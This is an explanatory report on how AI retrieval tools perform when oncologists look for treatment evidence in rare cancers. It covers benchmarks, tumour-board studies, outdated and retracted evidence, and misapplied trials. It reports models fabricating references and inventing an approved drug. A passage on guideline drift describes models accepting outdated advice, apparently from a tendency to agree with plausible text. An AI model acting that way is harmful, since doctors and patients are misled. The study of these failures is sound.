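Retrieval raised GPT-5.2's score by 26 percentage points in Lee and colleagues' study, but it made the answers slightly worse in Kim and colleagues' study. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, because Lee and colleagues chose cases that few texts describe. Rare cancers are more like those cases.

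Finding the right report was still difficult. Lee and colleagues tested 15 search models, and nine ranked the right report first for fewer than half of the questions. The best, BGE-large, ranked it first for 64.3% and in the top five for 82.9%. MedCPT, the model that Kim and colleagues used, ranked it first for only 20.8%. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of vectors, ranked it first for 56.0%, better than all but two of the newer models. BM25 may do well because rare conditions tend to have unusual names.

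When the search returned the wrong report, GPT-5.2 seems to have been only slightly less accurate than when it answered from memory. With one report per question, the search found the right report for 64.3% of questions, and the model answered 76.8% of all questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the right report, it answered 89.8% correctly. If it was equally accurate whenever the search found the right report, it must have scored about 53% on the remaining questions, compared with 56% from memory. This estimate is rough, because the questions on which the search fails may also be harder to answer.

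Giving a model more to read didn't always help. OpenBioLLM did much worse with three reports than with one, probably because it can process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and an average report has 2,730. A more elaborate search didn't always give better results either. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 51.8% without any reports and about 77% with five retrieved reports, but a deep-research agent based on the same model, with access to the case reports and the web, scored 53.5%.

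Even when given the right report, GPT-5.2 got about one question in ten wrong. Lee and colleagues had another model sort the errors and checked some of its work by hand. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading general models, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. Some answers combined several treatments or added later steps that the report did not include. In the oncologist's case, a model might recommend the drug in a case report plus a second drug that the patient never received. Other answers left out a condition that the correct answer depended on.

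Some of these errors may have been medically reasonable recommendations, because the grading accepted only the procedure in the report as the main recommendation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have more than one suitable answer. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and graded the answers, which could have favoured its own answers. Physicians checked 100 of the grades and agreed with 93, so the grading was probably fairly accurate.

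There are better reasons not to apply the 82% to rare cancers. Only 12 of the 639 questions are classed as oncology, though some cancer operations may appear under surgery. GPT-5.2 answered seven of the 12 (58.3%) correctly from memory, but with so few questions the true rate could be from about 28% to 85%. The collection also always contained the right report, whereas the oncologist's tool may not have access to the one she needs. Lee and colleagues also dropped reports in which doctors had simply applied a standard procedure to a rare disease, but for a rare sarcoma, she may want to know whether a standard drug works.

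OGCaReBench also treats one published case as the right answer, so a model can match the report and still recommend a treatment that fails most patients. The benchmark shows that retrieval can find a precedent, which is sometimes the best evidence available but still comes from a single patient.

The questions also differ from what doctors type, which is a common weakness. Each is a paragraph or two of careful history, while the oncologist entered three facts. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that most evaluations use hypothetical or exam-style questions. They built their own evaluation from 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence.

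### From a good answer to a better decision

A correct answer makes no difference if the doctor would have done the same thing anyway. To find out whether a tool improves decisions, researchers need to know what the doctor would have done without it. Many studies instead measure concordance, the share of cases in which the tool's recommendation matches that of experts.

*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Malek and colleagues, 2025) used past cases from a molecular tumour board in Tübingen, Germany, which chooses drugs according to the genetic alterations in a patient's tumour. The researchers connected Llama-2-7b, a small Meta model from 2023, to a PubMed search and asked it for the best treatment for each combination of cancer and mutation. It answered each query twice, giving 40 answers in total.

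About 17% of the references did not exist, even though the model had real papers to cite. In 45% of the answers, at least one cited paper described the treatment that the board had chosen, but only 25% of the answers named that treatment. So at least one answer in five cited a paper describing the board's choice but did not name the treatment.

The recommendations also seemed to depend on who wrote the query. When software generated the queries, 32% of the recommendations matched the board's and 16% were plausible alternatives. When a clinician wrote them for the same cases, 25% matched and 37.5% were plausible alternatives. The total share of usable recommendations was higher with the clinician's queries, at 62.5% compared with 48%, but the study was so small that this may be chance.

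Newer models would almost certainly do better, since GPT-5.2 made much better use of its sources in Lee and colleagues' test. The plausible alternatives to the board's advice show why agreement with the board is a poor measure of benefit. A tool that always agreed with the board would add nothing to its decisions, though it could help a hospital that has no such board. An alternative might be better than the board's choice, but nobody can tell without giving it to patients.

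*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing decisions. It covered 17 patients whose cases were going before a head and neck tumour board in Mainz, Germany. The board first reached its recommendation as usual, then saw recommendations from two small models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The ethics committee allowed board members to change their decision only if a model's output revealed something they had overlooked or misjudged.

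The board substantially changed one patient's recommendation. Gemma's output had included an unexpected finding on the patient's CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added an examination to check it. One patient in 17 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 29%, so the study can't show whether such changes would be common or rare. It also provides little evidence about literature search, because the models had no retrieval and the useful finding came from the patient's own file.

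The board members were more enthusiastic in their questionnaires. In 30% of ratings for Gemma and 23% for gpt-oss, they judged that the model's answer could improve the decision. But they also noted potentially dangerous information in 27% of ratings for Gemma and 17% for gpt-oss. Among other mistakes, the models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents, or recommended further treatment after surgery for patients without the risk factors that would justify it.

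These errors were unlikely to hurt anyone because a group of specialists had already decided what to do. That was a sensible way to protect patients, but it made the models' benefits much easier to detect in the study than their harms. In practice, an oncologist reads the tool's answer before she has decided, and she may be reading it alone.

OpenEvidence had only a modest effect on decisions in a small Mayo Clinic study. *The Use of an Artificial Intelligence Platform OpenEvidence to Augment Clinical Decision-Making* (Hurt, Stephenson and colleagues) tested the tool on five past patient cases, covering high blood pressure, high cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, depression and obesity. Four physicians rated its answers from 0 to 4. They found the answers clear, relevant and well supported, but rated the impact on decisions at only 1.95, because the tool mostly reinforced plans the doctors already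 had.

In its announcement, *Mayo Clinic study*, OpenEvidence says that its tool "performs comparably" to physicians' decision-making, which is a generous reading of ratings on five cases. It also describes the research as independent of the company, though Philip and Kurian (2026) write in *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, that OpenEvidence launched in collaboration with the Mayo Clinic Platform. More studies have appeared since, but *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint review of those published up to January 2026, still describes the evidence as heterogeneous.

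Doctors treat high blood pressure every day, so it is not surprising that they learned little about it. An oncologist treating a rare sarcoma may not already have a plan for a tool to reinforce, so the tool has more room to change the decision, for better or worse. Hurt and colleagues call for prospective trials in complex cases and with teams from several disciplines, and rare cancers would fit into such trials.

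### Whether patients do better

None of these studies measured survival, side effects or time to the right treatment in people with a rare cancer. The closest evidence on patient outcomes comes from a trial in primary care. Researchers introduced an AI tool into routine visits at 16 clinics and made patient outcomes the main measure, according to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026). The clinicians' notes and treatment plans improved, but patient outcomes did not, at least in the short term.

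That result may not carry over to cancer. Many people who visit a primary care clinic will recover or stay stable under any reasonable plan, so a slightly better plan makes little difference. The choice of drug for a growing sarcoma could matter much more. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that patients benefit whenever experts prefer a treatment plan.

A survival trial of a literature-search tool would be very hard to run in a rare cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that useful evidence the doctor would miss exists for 30% of patients, that the tool finds it for 60% of those, and that the doctor then chooses a better treatment half the time. Only 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9% of patients get a better treatment. If it cuts their death rate by 30%, the death rate in the whole group falls by about 2.7%, which is a hazard ratio of 0.973. The formula for trial size then gives

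*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.973)² ≈ 42,000 deaths

compared with 247 for a trial that gives the better drug to everyone in one group. No trial in a single rare cancer could come close to 42,000. The lack of a survival result is therefore weak evidence against the tools. It also means that anyone who claims they save lives in rare cancers is extrapolating.

Researchers could get a useful answer from far fewer patients by measuring something closer to the decision. They could count the days until a patient reaches a reference centre, measure the share of patients who join a trial, or ask specialists to compare treatment plans without knowing which ones involved the tool. One randomised trial listed on the website Syfrah compares OpenEvidence with ChatGPT, but its secondary outcomes are speed and confidence in the decision, measured within a single session. Greater confidence is a doubtful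 benefit because a doctor can be confident about the wrong drug.

### Gains that do not need a perfect answer

The four premises apply to a tool that recommends a treatment. A tool can also help in ways that are easier to check, and for rare cancers these may be more useful.

An oncologist can use an AI tool to look for open trials. If it suggests a trial that has closed or won't accept her patient, she can find this out from the public register or a phone call. Suppose that one suggestion in five is a trial the patient could join, and that each suggestion takes ten minutes to check. She would then spend about 50 minutes to find each suitable trial, which is worthwhile for a patient whose standard drug has failed. Missing a trial is the more serious error, because she may stop looking if the tool reports that there are none.

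Searching published papers is a poor way to find a trial that a patient can join, since most of them describe trials that have already finished recruiting. The tool needs a current trial register and preferably the patient's genetic results. OneOncology's planned link to trial-matching systems would be more useful for this than a larger collection of journals.

Prompting a referral requires even less of the tool. It only has to point out that the disease is rare and that some hospitals specialise in it, not identify the best drug for clear-cell sarcoma. The evidence for referral, at least before surgery, is also stronger than that for many individual drugs. French patients at reference centres at that stage had a death rate about a third lower. The prompt would therefore help most when a doctor first finds a suspicious lump. It would help less once an oncologist is asking what to give after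 an anthracycline, though specialists at a centre may still know of a trial or question the diagnosis.

An AI tool could also make doctors less likely to refer patients to a reference centre. An oncologist who asks which drug to give next and gets a fluent answer with citations may feel she has already consulted an expert. Developers could reduce this risk by putting advice to contact a reference centre at the top of every answer about a rare cancer.

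Preparing a case for a tumour board is another promising use, because several specialists will examine the tool's output. Berman and colleagues propose that clinicians refine the queries, the model drafts recommendations and the board corrects them. They cite an international analysis in which molecular testing and discussion took a median of 38.4 days (range 12.4 to 86). A faster literature search could shorten only part of that time, and their experiment tested the quality of the answers but not the time saved.

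In Mainz, the models were most useful for checking whether a case file was complete. An overlooked scan or missing test result can delay a decision until the next meeting, and doctors can easily verify the models' findings against the patient's file. However, the models may suggest too many examinations. For seven of the 17 patients, gpt-oss suggested more examinations instead of giving a clear treatment recommendation.

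The broadest argument for the tools is access. A hospital far from any specialist may have no molecular tumour board and no colleague who has seen the disease, so even a mediocre literature search could be an improvement. The technology needn't be expensive. Buhr and colleagues ran both models on an ordinary laptop, which also kept patient data inside the hospital, and OpenEvidence is free for health professionals. TechTarget reports that clinicians with under ten years in practice sent OpenEvidence an average of 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with at least 20 years.

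But access to a tool depends on where the doctor works. OpenEvidence has withdrawn from the European Union and the United Kingdom, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, so a general oncologist in rural Germany can't rely on it. Even when a doctor learns about a drug, the patient may not get it, because the hospital may be unable to obtain it, the insurer may refuse to pay, or the only open trial may be in another country.

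The access argument also has a weakness, because the doctors with the most to learn from an answer are usually the least able to notice that it is wrong. A sarcoma specialist would spot a response rate taken from the wrong subtype, but a general oncologist might act on it. The questions may pose a similar problem, since Berman and colleagues found that queries from a clinician on the board produced more usable recommendations than automatic ones did.

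An AI tool's benefit to a remote hospital should be judged against the other help the hospital can get. If a reference centre will discuss a patient remotely, as in France, the oncologist would probably gain most by using the tool to prepare for the discussion, for example by checking which test results the centre will want. The tool could add much more where no centre offers this, but the oncologist would have nobody to catch its mistakes.

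## Outdated evidence

An oncologist working alone with an AI tool could easily fail to notice that a recommendation is out of date. Evidence becomes outdated when later evidence overturns or replaces it, not simply because it is old. Doctors have given doxorubicin, an anthracycline, for sarcoma for decades, and it is still the usual first drug. The 2011 series of 11 patients with clear-cell sarcoma is worth reading until someone publishes a better one. A newer study isn't necessarily better, since it may be a conference abstract on nine patients.

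*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives an idea of how often medical answers change. It uses reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses the studies on a question and often updates its review years later. The conclusion changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, or a third, most often from too little evidence to a clear answer. Because most conclusions did not change, a tool that discarded everything over five years old would lose a lot of sound evidence, and for a rare sarcoma it might lose all of it.

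Outdated evidence can get into an answer for six reasons, and they arise at different steps.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Step that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The model has read nothing about a drug approved since its training | Writing from memory |
| Delay in indexing | A result is public but not yet in the index | Building the index |
| Replaced guideline version | Old and new editions sit side by side | Updating the index, ranking |
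| Reversed result | A promising first trial outranks the larger trial that contradicted it | Ranking, writing |
| Withdrawn approval | The index holds papers on the drug but not the regulator's notice | Building the index |
| Retracted paper | The index holds a copy from before the retraction | Updating the index |

### What a model remembers

In August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved dordaviprone for diffuse midline glioma, a rare brain tumour, when the tumour carries a particular mutation and has grown despite earlier treatment. GPT-4o's training text ends in 2023, so the model may describe the drug as experimental and use its laboratory name, ONC201. A search would fix the problem if the index contained the approval and the software matched the two names. The new evidence is also fairly weak, because the approval rests on how often tumours shrank in patients without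 a comparison group.

Models do badly on new drugs in general. Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou studied six models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families in a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. Kim and colleagues, who cite the paper, describe the models' performance on questions about newly approved drugs as consistently low but give no percentages.

Developers could try to keep a model current by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new facts. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *FineTuneBench* on five models, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell. The medical part used 125 real changes in practice from sources such as UpToDate. One was that doctors in the United States may now give pitolisant, a drug for narcolepsy, from the age of 6 instead of 18. They trained each model on 50 changes it didn't already know, then tested it with short patient cases that depended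 on the same facts. Across the medical changes and a similar set of programming changes, the models averaged 19% correct. Google's two models, both versions of Gemini 1.5, learned almost nothing, which pulled the average down. OpenAI's models could often repeat an answer they had trained on but failed when the question was asked differently. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for later ones.

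A model can give an outdated answer even when its training text included the newer one. Vladika and colleagues put their 512 changed questions to eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, without retrieval. Each model had to choose whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated answer for 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of questions, with GPT-4o at 39.4%. Choosing at random among the three options would give the outdated answer a third of the time, so these results suggest that the models were poor at identifying the current answer, rather than that they strongly preferred the old one.

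Repetition in the training text is a likelier explanation for this than the training cutoff, because Cochrane had published most of the newer reviews before the models' training text ended. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often it mentions each review. The earlier reviews had the most mentions, because other writers had had longer to discuss them, and they probably influenced the model most.

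AI tools answer questions about drugs much more accurately when they look up the official label, the prescribing information that the FDA approves, than when they answer from memory. In *FDARxBench* (2026), models averaged 0.22 out of 1 on factual questions about drug labels when they answered from memory, and about 0.8 when given the right passage. They did worse when given the whole label, so the tool still has to find the right passage.

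### Two editions of a guideline

A search can return an outdated edition of the right guideline. If a new edition changes only one drug in a paragraph, the two versions score almost the same in a similarity search. An operator who licenses the guideline can delete the old edition when the publisher sends a new one. Review articles that quote the old edition are harder to deal with, because they have not been withdrawn and so stay in the index.

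Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models accept current medical advice and reject outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from the HIV and diabetes guidelines in force in February 2025 and wrote an "outdated" version of each that contradicted it. Language models turned these recommendations into 4,290 patient scenarios, and seven models, including some that had written the scenarios, had to accept or reject the advice in them. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, accepted 92% and rejected 27.8%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model from Mistral, rejected the most outdated advice, at 80%.

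This test doesn't measure memory alone, because Wu, Xu and colleagues made up the outdated versions and the models may never have seen them before. A model that agreed with everything would accept 100% of the current advice and reject none of the outdated advice, and GPT-4o's results lean toward this pattern. The weakness may therefore be partly a tendency to agree with plausible medical text. If so, the oncologist is probably safer asking which drug the current guideline recommends than asking whether the drug she has in mind is right.

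Retrieval helped all the models accept current advice, but it made two of the smaller ones worse at rejecting outdated advice. Llama-3-8B also endorsed both the current and outdated versions of the same recommendation more often, and its score for such conflicts rose from 0.45 without retrieval to 0.70 with it. When the researchers combined retrieval with fine-tuning that rewarded the current version, the score fell to 0.26. But a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't fine-tune the model inside it. Cancer guidelines may also be harder for models, since they change more often and their flowcharts depend on a patient's earlier treatment.

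### Olaratumab

Olaratumab went from recommended to abandoned as a sarcoma treatment within a few years. It is an antibody that blocks PDGFR-α, a receptor that helps some tumours grow. *Olaratumab*, a review of the drug, describes the phase 2 trial that established its reputation, in which 133 patients with advanced soft tissue sarcoma received doxorubicin either alone or with olaratumab. Patients who got both drugs lived a median of 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for the others. *Real-world experience with doxorubicin and olaratumab in soft tissue sarcomas* gives the hazard ratio as 0.46, which means that olaratumab appeared to cut the death rate by more than half.

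The trial's main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, rather than overall survival. It rose only from 4.1 to 6.6 months. The *p*-value was 0.0615, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the result counted as a success because the investigators had set the threshold in advance at almost 0.20. Such a loose threshold is reasonable for deciding whether to test a drug in a larger trial, but it carries a high risk of a false positive.

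The FDA used this evidence to grant olaratumab accelerated approval in 2016. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early results as long as it confirms the benefit later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave a similar conditional authorisation, and Canada, South Korea and Brazil also approved the drug.

The confirmatory trial, ANNOUNCE, provided much stronger evidence. In *Effect of Doxorubicin Plus Olaratumab vs Doxorubicin Plus Placebo on Survival*, Tap, Wagner and colleagues report that 509 patients in 25 countries received doxorubicin with either olaratumab or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Median survival was 20.4 months with olaratumab and 19.7 months without it. The hazard ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.30), so a benefit close to the first trial's hazard ratio of 0.46 is very unlikely. Progression-free survival was slightly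 shorter with olaratumab, at 5.4 months compared with 6.8.

Part of the original difference in survival came from the comparison group. Patients who received only doxorubicin lived five months longer in ANNOUNCE than in the phase 2 trial. Chance can easily produce a gap like that when each group has fewer than 70 patients with a mix of sarcoma subtypes. Patients and doctors in the first trial also knew who was getting the new drug, which may have affected the patients' later care. The ANNOUNCE investigators seem to have suspected that the first result was too good, since they designed their trial to detect a smaller benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.723.

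The news then took a long time to reach the sources a literature search would cover. Eli Lilly, the manufacturer, announced on 18 January 2019 that ANNOUNCE had failed, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). *FDA on Lilly's Lartruvo* (Brennan, 2019) reported that both the EMA and the FDA issued warnings within a week, and that the FDA advised doctors not to start new patients on olaratumab (brand name Lartruvo) outside a study. But the company didn't ask the FDA to revoke the licence until September. The revocation took effect on 25 February 2020, according to the FDA's *Eli Lilly and Co.; Announcement of the Revocation of the Biologics License* (2020), which came out in July. *JAMA* published the full trial in April 2020.

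For nearly 15 months, a tool that searched only full journal papers could have found the phase 2 trial but not the trial that overturned it. Better ranking would not have helped, because the later trial was not in the index. A tool that also indexed regulators' warnings could have found the right answer within days.

### How the first result can still come up

Both trials are now in PubMed, and a good tool should find ANNOUNCE. A search that favours highly cited papers could still list the phase 2 trial first. That trial was published more than three years earlier, so it has had longer to collect citations, and researchers who now write that olaratumab failed usually cite it to explain what failed. Its citation count also includes the ANNOUNCE paper, which refuted it.

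Suppose a developer adds a small bonus for citations to the similarity score:

score = similarity + 0.05 × log₁₀(number of citations)

Scopus, a citation database, listed 282 citations of *Effect of Doxorubicin Plus Olaratumab vs Doxorubicin Plus Placebo on Survival*, the ANNOUNCE paper. If the paper's similarity to the question is 0.91, it scores 0.91 + 0.05 × 2.45 = 1.03. If the phase 2 paper has a similarity of 0.90 and a hypothetical 900 citations, it scores 0.90 + 0.05 × 2.95 = 1.05 and ranks first, even though ANNOUNCE fits the question better.

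Ranking second does little harm if the software passes sixteen passages to the model, because both trials will be among them. The bigger danger is that most of the other passages will come from 2017 reviews. One of them, *Systemic treatment in advanced soft tissue sarcoma*, called the phase 2 result "a possible breakthrough", which was fair at the time. A model that gets ten passages in favour of olaratumab and one against may treat the one as a dissenting view. A fast search that passes on only a few passages might leave it out.

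This failure is plausible but has not been measured, and olaratumab is probably an easy case because ANNOUNCE appeared in a leading journal and many models will have learned of the drug's failure in training. The problem is more worrying for a drug that only a few hundred people a year could use, where the second trial may be a short paper in a specialist journal. Olaratumab would be wrong for the oncologist's patient anyway, because both trials excluded anyone who had already had an anthracycline.

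### A sarcoma drug withdrawn in 2026

Tazemetostat is a more recent case and a harder one for a search. The FDA approved it in 2020, as Tazverik, for patients aged 16 or over with epithelioid sarcoma that surgeons cannot completely remove. This rare sarcoma has few other treatments. On 9 March 2026 the manufacturer, Ipsen (2026), announced that it was withdrawing the drug for all uses in all its markets. If a tool recommends tazemetostat today, American doctors can no longer prescribe it in the normal way. Ipsen is also closing the programmes that gave some patients access outside trials.

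The reason was a rise in new blood cancers. According to the FDA, 18 of the 318 patients (5.7%) who took tazemetostat in the SYMPHONY-1 trial developed one, and three of them died. The control group had no such cases. The risk was known when the drug was approved, but the rate was then thought to be 1.7%.

SYMPHONY-1 enrolled people with follicular lymphoma, so the evidence that ended tazemetostat's use in sarcoma came from a trial with no sarcoma patients. If the oncologist asks about epithelioid sarcoma, the closest matches in a journal index will be the earlier sarcoma studies, whose text has not changed. Those studies may still be right about how often tumours shrank, but the balance between that benefit and the harm has changed. A tool can only account for this if its search also covers safety notices. The FDA's alert names both diseases, so it would match her question if it were in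 the index.

The size of the risk in sarcoma is uncertain. The lymphoma patients took tazemetostat with lenalidomide and rituximab, and the combination may have been more dangerous than tazemetostat alone. But the control group took the same two other drugs and had no cases, and in its notice the FDA treats the risk as outweighing the benefit for the drug as a whole. An oncologist with a patient already taking tazemetostat needs to know about the withdrawal immediately, even if she disagrees with it.

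A model's training may make it slower to warn her. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. FDA labels don't have this imbalance, but the language models showed the same pattern as the prose. The test used multiple-choice questions about contraindications (reasons not to give a drug), so it doesn't directly measure what happens after a withdrawal. The result suggests that a tool should search separately for warnings rather than rely on finding them among the papers on benefit.

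### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when honest error or fraud has made its findings unreliable. The text usually stays online with a retraction notice. If a tool's index holds a copy from before the retraction, that copy will lack the notice. Even an up-to-date copy can lose the notice when the software splits the paper into passages, because the word "retracted" may appear only in the title.

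Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five prompts correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Claude 3.5 did so for seven and Gemini 2.5 for six.

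SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus are sold for scientific research, but none of them answered every question correctly for any paper. SciSpace also included eight of the 15 papers in its topic overviews without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included two. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may search databases that don't synchronise regularly with PubMed, but they couldn't check this. They analysed OpenEvidence separately on the medical papers it covers. It did well on the topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

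Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools reliably, and the requirement for five correct answers is strict. The sample also includes a trial of the Mediterranean diet that *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and replaced with a corrected version. The new version reached much the same conclusion, so repeating the original finding would do little harm. For doctors, the most important result is the number of retracted papers that the overviews left unmarked, because doctors are unlikely to ask about retraction unless they already suspect something.

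Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 about 93 retracted papers on stem cells, and GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work. Each question asked which study had reached a particular conclusion, so the retracted paper was the correct answer, but GPT-4o should have mentioned the retraction. It did so for about six in ten of the retracted papers it used, and Grok 3 did so for fewer than half. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers. When Yao and colleagues tested the models on 20 sound papers, none of the models wrongly labelled any as retracted.

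Labenbacher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which more than 70% of prompts led ChatGPT to draw on retracted cancer imaging papers without acknowledging the retraction. For a common cancer, one retracted paper among hundreds may hardly change the answer. But if only four papers exist on a sarcoma subtype and one is retracted, a quarter of the tool's evidence may be unreliable.

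### When the newer study is the worse one

If developers made their tools favour recent papers, this would work for olaratumab now, but it would have failed in 2017. The phase 2 trial was then the newest major result, so the tools would have ranked it above the older trials that supported doxorubicin alone.

There was already reason for caution in 2017. *Systemic Therapy in Metastatic or Unresectable Well-Differentiated/Dedifferentiated Liposarcoma*, a review from that year, pointed out that the striking gain in survival with olaratumab didn't match the modest gain in progression-free survival, and that nobody knew how the drug worked in sarcoma. Only 23 of the 133 patients had liposarcoma, the review's subject, and just eight of those had received olaratumab. A useful answer in 2017 would have named olaratumab as an approved option, pointed out the mismatch and added that a trial of about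 500 patients was due to report.

Ignoring every early result would be just as wrong. RAPS, a professional organisation for regulatory staff, reports on 93 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and May 2017. Later trials had confirmed the benefit of 51 (55%), and only five (5%) had left the market. The other 37 (40%) were still unconfirmed, so the final failure rate was bound to be higher than 5%. Confirmation took a median of 3.4 years, and a patient whose cancer is growing may not be able to wait that long.

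Ranking studies by date alone is therefore unreliable. A newer study replaces an older one if it answers the same question and is at least as strong. A small retrospective series published in 2021 wouldn't overturn ANNOUNCE, however good its results, because doctors had chosen who received the drug. Safety is an exception, since a serious new harm can justify stopping a drug before anyone has run a trial to measure it. Official decisions are another exception, so a tool should report a withdrawal from the date it takes effect, even if older and stronger studies favoured the drug.

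### Keeping answers current

The easiest improvement is to show a date next to each citation. An oncologist who sees that the only support for a drug is from 2016 has a reason to look for something later. The date should be that of the original evidence, because a 2025 review can repeat a 2016 result and make it look new. Dates would not help with tazemetostat, though, since a doctor has no reason to distrust a 2020 trial in a rare sarcoma just because it is six years old.

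Guidelines need a version label as well as a year because an expert body may issue several versions in one year. The tool could then rank only the current edition and show older ones on request. This should prevent most errors caused by replaced editions, as long as the publisher sends every update promptly and the label stays attached to each passage. A model could still repeat old advice from its training data. Vladika and colleagues found that adding the first PubMed result to the question improved the answers, but they warn that models sometimes fail to use the search results.

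Retractions should be the easiest problem to solve. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking each reference against the retraction notices in PubMed and Crossref, a service that registers identifiers for journal articles. Software can do this by comparing identifiers after the model has written the answer, without judging the science. Some tools didn't run this check reliably in 2025, which is hard to excuse. The check can't catch a retracted finding that the model repeats from memory without a citation, or a review that looks sound but relied on a retracted paper.

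Reversed trials are harder to detect, because there is no official notice that one trial has overturned another. A tool could run a second search for later papers that cite the trial it is about to recommend. For the phase 2 trial of olaratumab, the same citations that raise its ranking would lead the tool to ANNOUNCE, which overturned its result. Searching a trial register would also find finished studies that have not yet been published. Both searches take extra time, so they fit better into a five-minute report than into an answer given in under five seconds.

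Developers can use a curated database for information on drug approvals. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston built an experimental assistant on one called the Molecular Oncology Almanac, which matches approved drugs to genetic changes in tumours. Dougherty's *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist’s Assistant* describes how the assistant retrieves entries from the database and passes them to GPT-4o. The assistant answered about 100 realistic queries from oncologists with 93% accuracy. With that number of queries, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

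GPT-4o without the database had scored between 85.9% and 89.3%, but on the researchers' own prompts rather than the oncologists' queries, so the difference doesn't show how much the database contributed. On the researchers' prompts, the version with the database outperformed the model alone, which is better evidence that the database helps.

When no approved drug existed for a patient, the assistant sometimes made one up. After the researchers reduced the randomness in the model's word choice, it reported that it had found no approved option. This fix is important for rare cancers, which will often have no approved drug. The researchers also let the user choose a region, such as the United States or the European Union, because a drug approved in one may not be approved in the other. The assistant is for research only, and it covers drugs matched to genetic changes, so it would help little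 with a choice between ordinary chemotherapy drugs.

Experts revise the Almanac monthly or quarterly as needed, so a drug withdrawn the day after an update could stay listed for up to three months. Official lists can take even longer to update. The FDA adds a drug to *Withdrawn*, its list of cancer drugs that have lost accelerated approval, only after publishing a formal notice or changing the label. It published olaratumab's notice 18 months after the company announced that the trial had failed.

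A tool should also check regulators' safety alerts every day. On 24 January 2019, the FDA added a warning about olaratumab to the top of its original approval announcement. A tool that had stored the page in 2016 and never fetched it again would have kept the approval without the warning.

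## Misapplied evidence

A tool with an up-to-date index can still cite evidence that doesn't fit the patient. Suppose it recommends vemurafenib for the oncologist's patient with clear-cell sarcoma and cites a real trial by Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015). Every patient in that trial had a tumour with a BRAF V600 mutation, including one with clear-cell sarcoma who responded to the drug. Vemurafenib blocks the faulty BRAF protein that this mutation produces, but most clear-cell sarcomas have a different genetic fault. If her patient's tumour lacks the mutation, the trial is no reason to expect the drug to work.

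Evidence misapplied in this way is harder to spot than a fabricated or misread source. The oncologist could catch a fabricated trial by clicking on the link, and a misread result, such as a claim that most clear-cell sarcomas in the trial shrank, by reading the paper. Here the link works, the paper is current and the tool's sentence matches it, so she can find the problem only by checking her patient's record.

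### How a patient can differ from the evidence

A response rate for "sarcoma" may not include anyone with a given patient's subtype. *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies with 3,141 patients, only nine of whom had a sarcoma. It gives a 60% response rate for sarcoma in one trial, but its table lists three sarcoma patients in that trial. No number of responses among three patients gives 60%, so the figure may be a statistical estimate or a mistake. An AI tool could repeat the figure exactly to a doctor whose patient has a subtype that the trial did not include.

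The exact mutation matters as well as the gene. In a trial described in the Chinese-language review *Research Progress of Targeted Therapy for BRAF Mutation*, 43% of 14 lung cancer patients with BRAF V600E responded to vemurafenib. The response rate was 4% among patients with BRAF mutations at other positions, across all tumour types. A laboratory report on a rare sarcoma could mention either kind of BRAF mutation, and a search for "BRAF sarcoma" would return the same papers for both.

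Biliary tract cancer, which is rare in Europe, shows why stage matters. The FDA (2022) approved dabrafenib with trametinib for solid tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation, partly because 46% of patients with biliary tract cancer had responded. But the approval covers only tumours that have spread or that surgeons cannot remove. A patient with an operable tumour could lose her chance of a cure if her doctor gave her the drugs instead of surgery.

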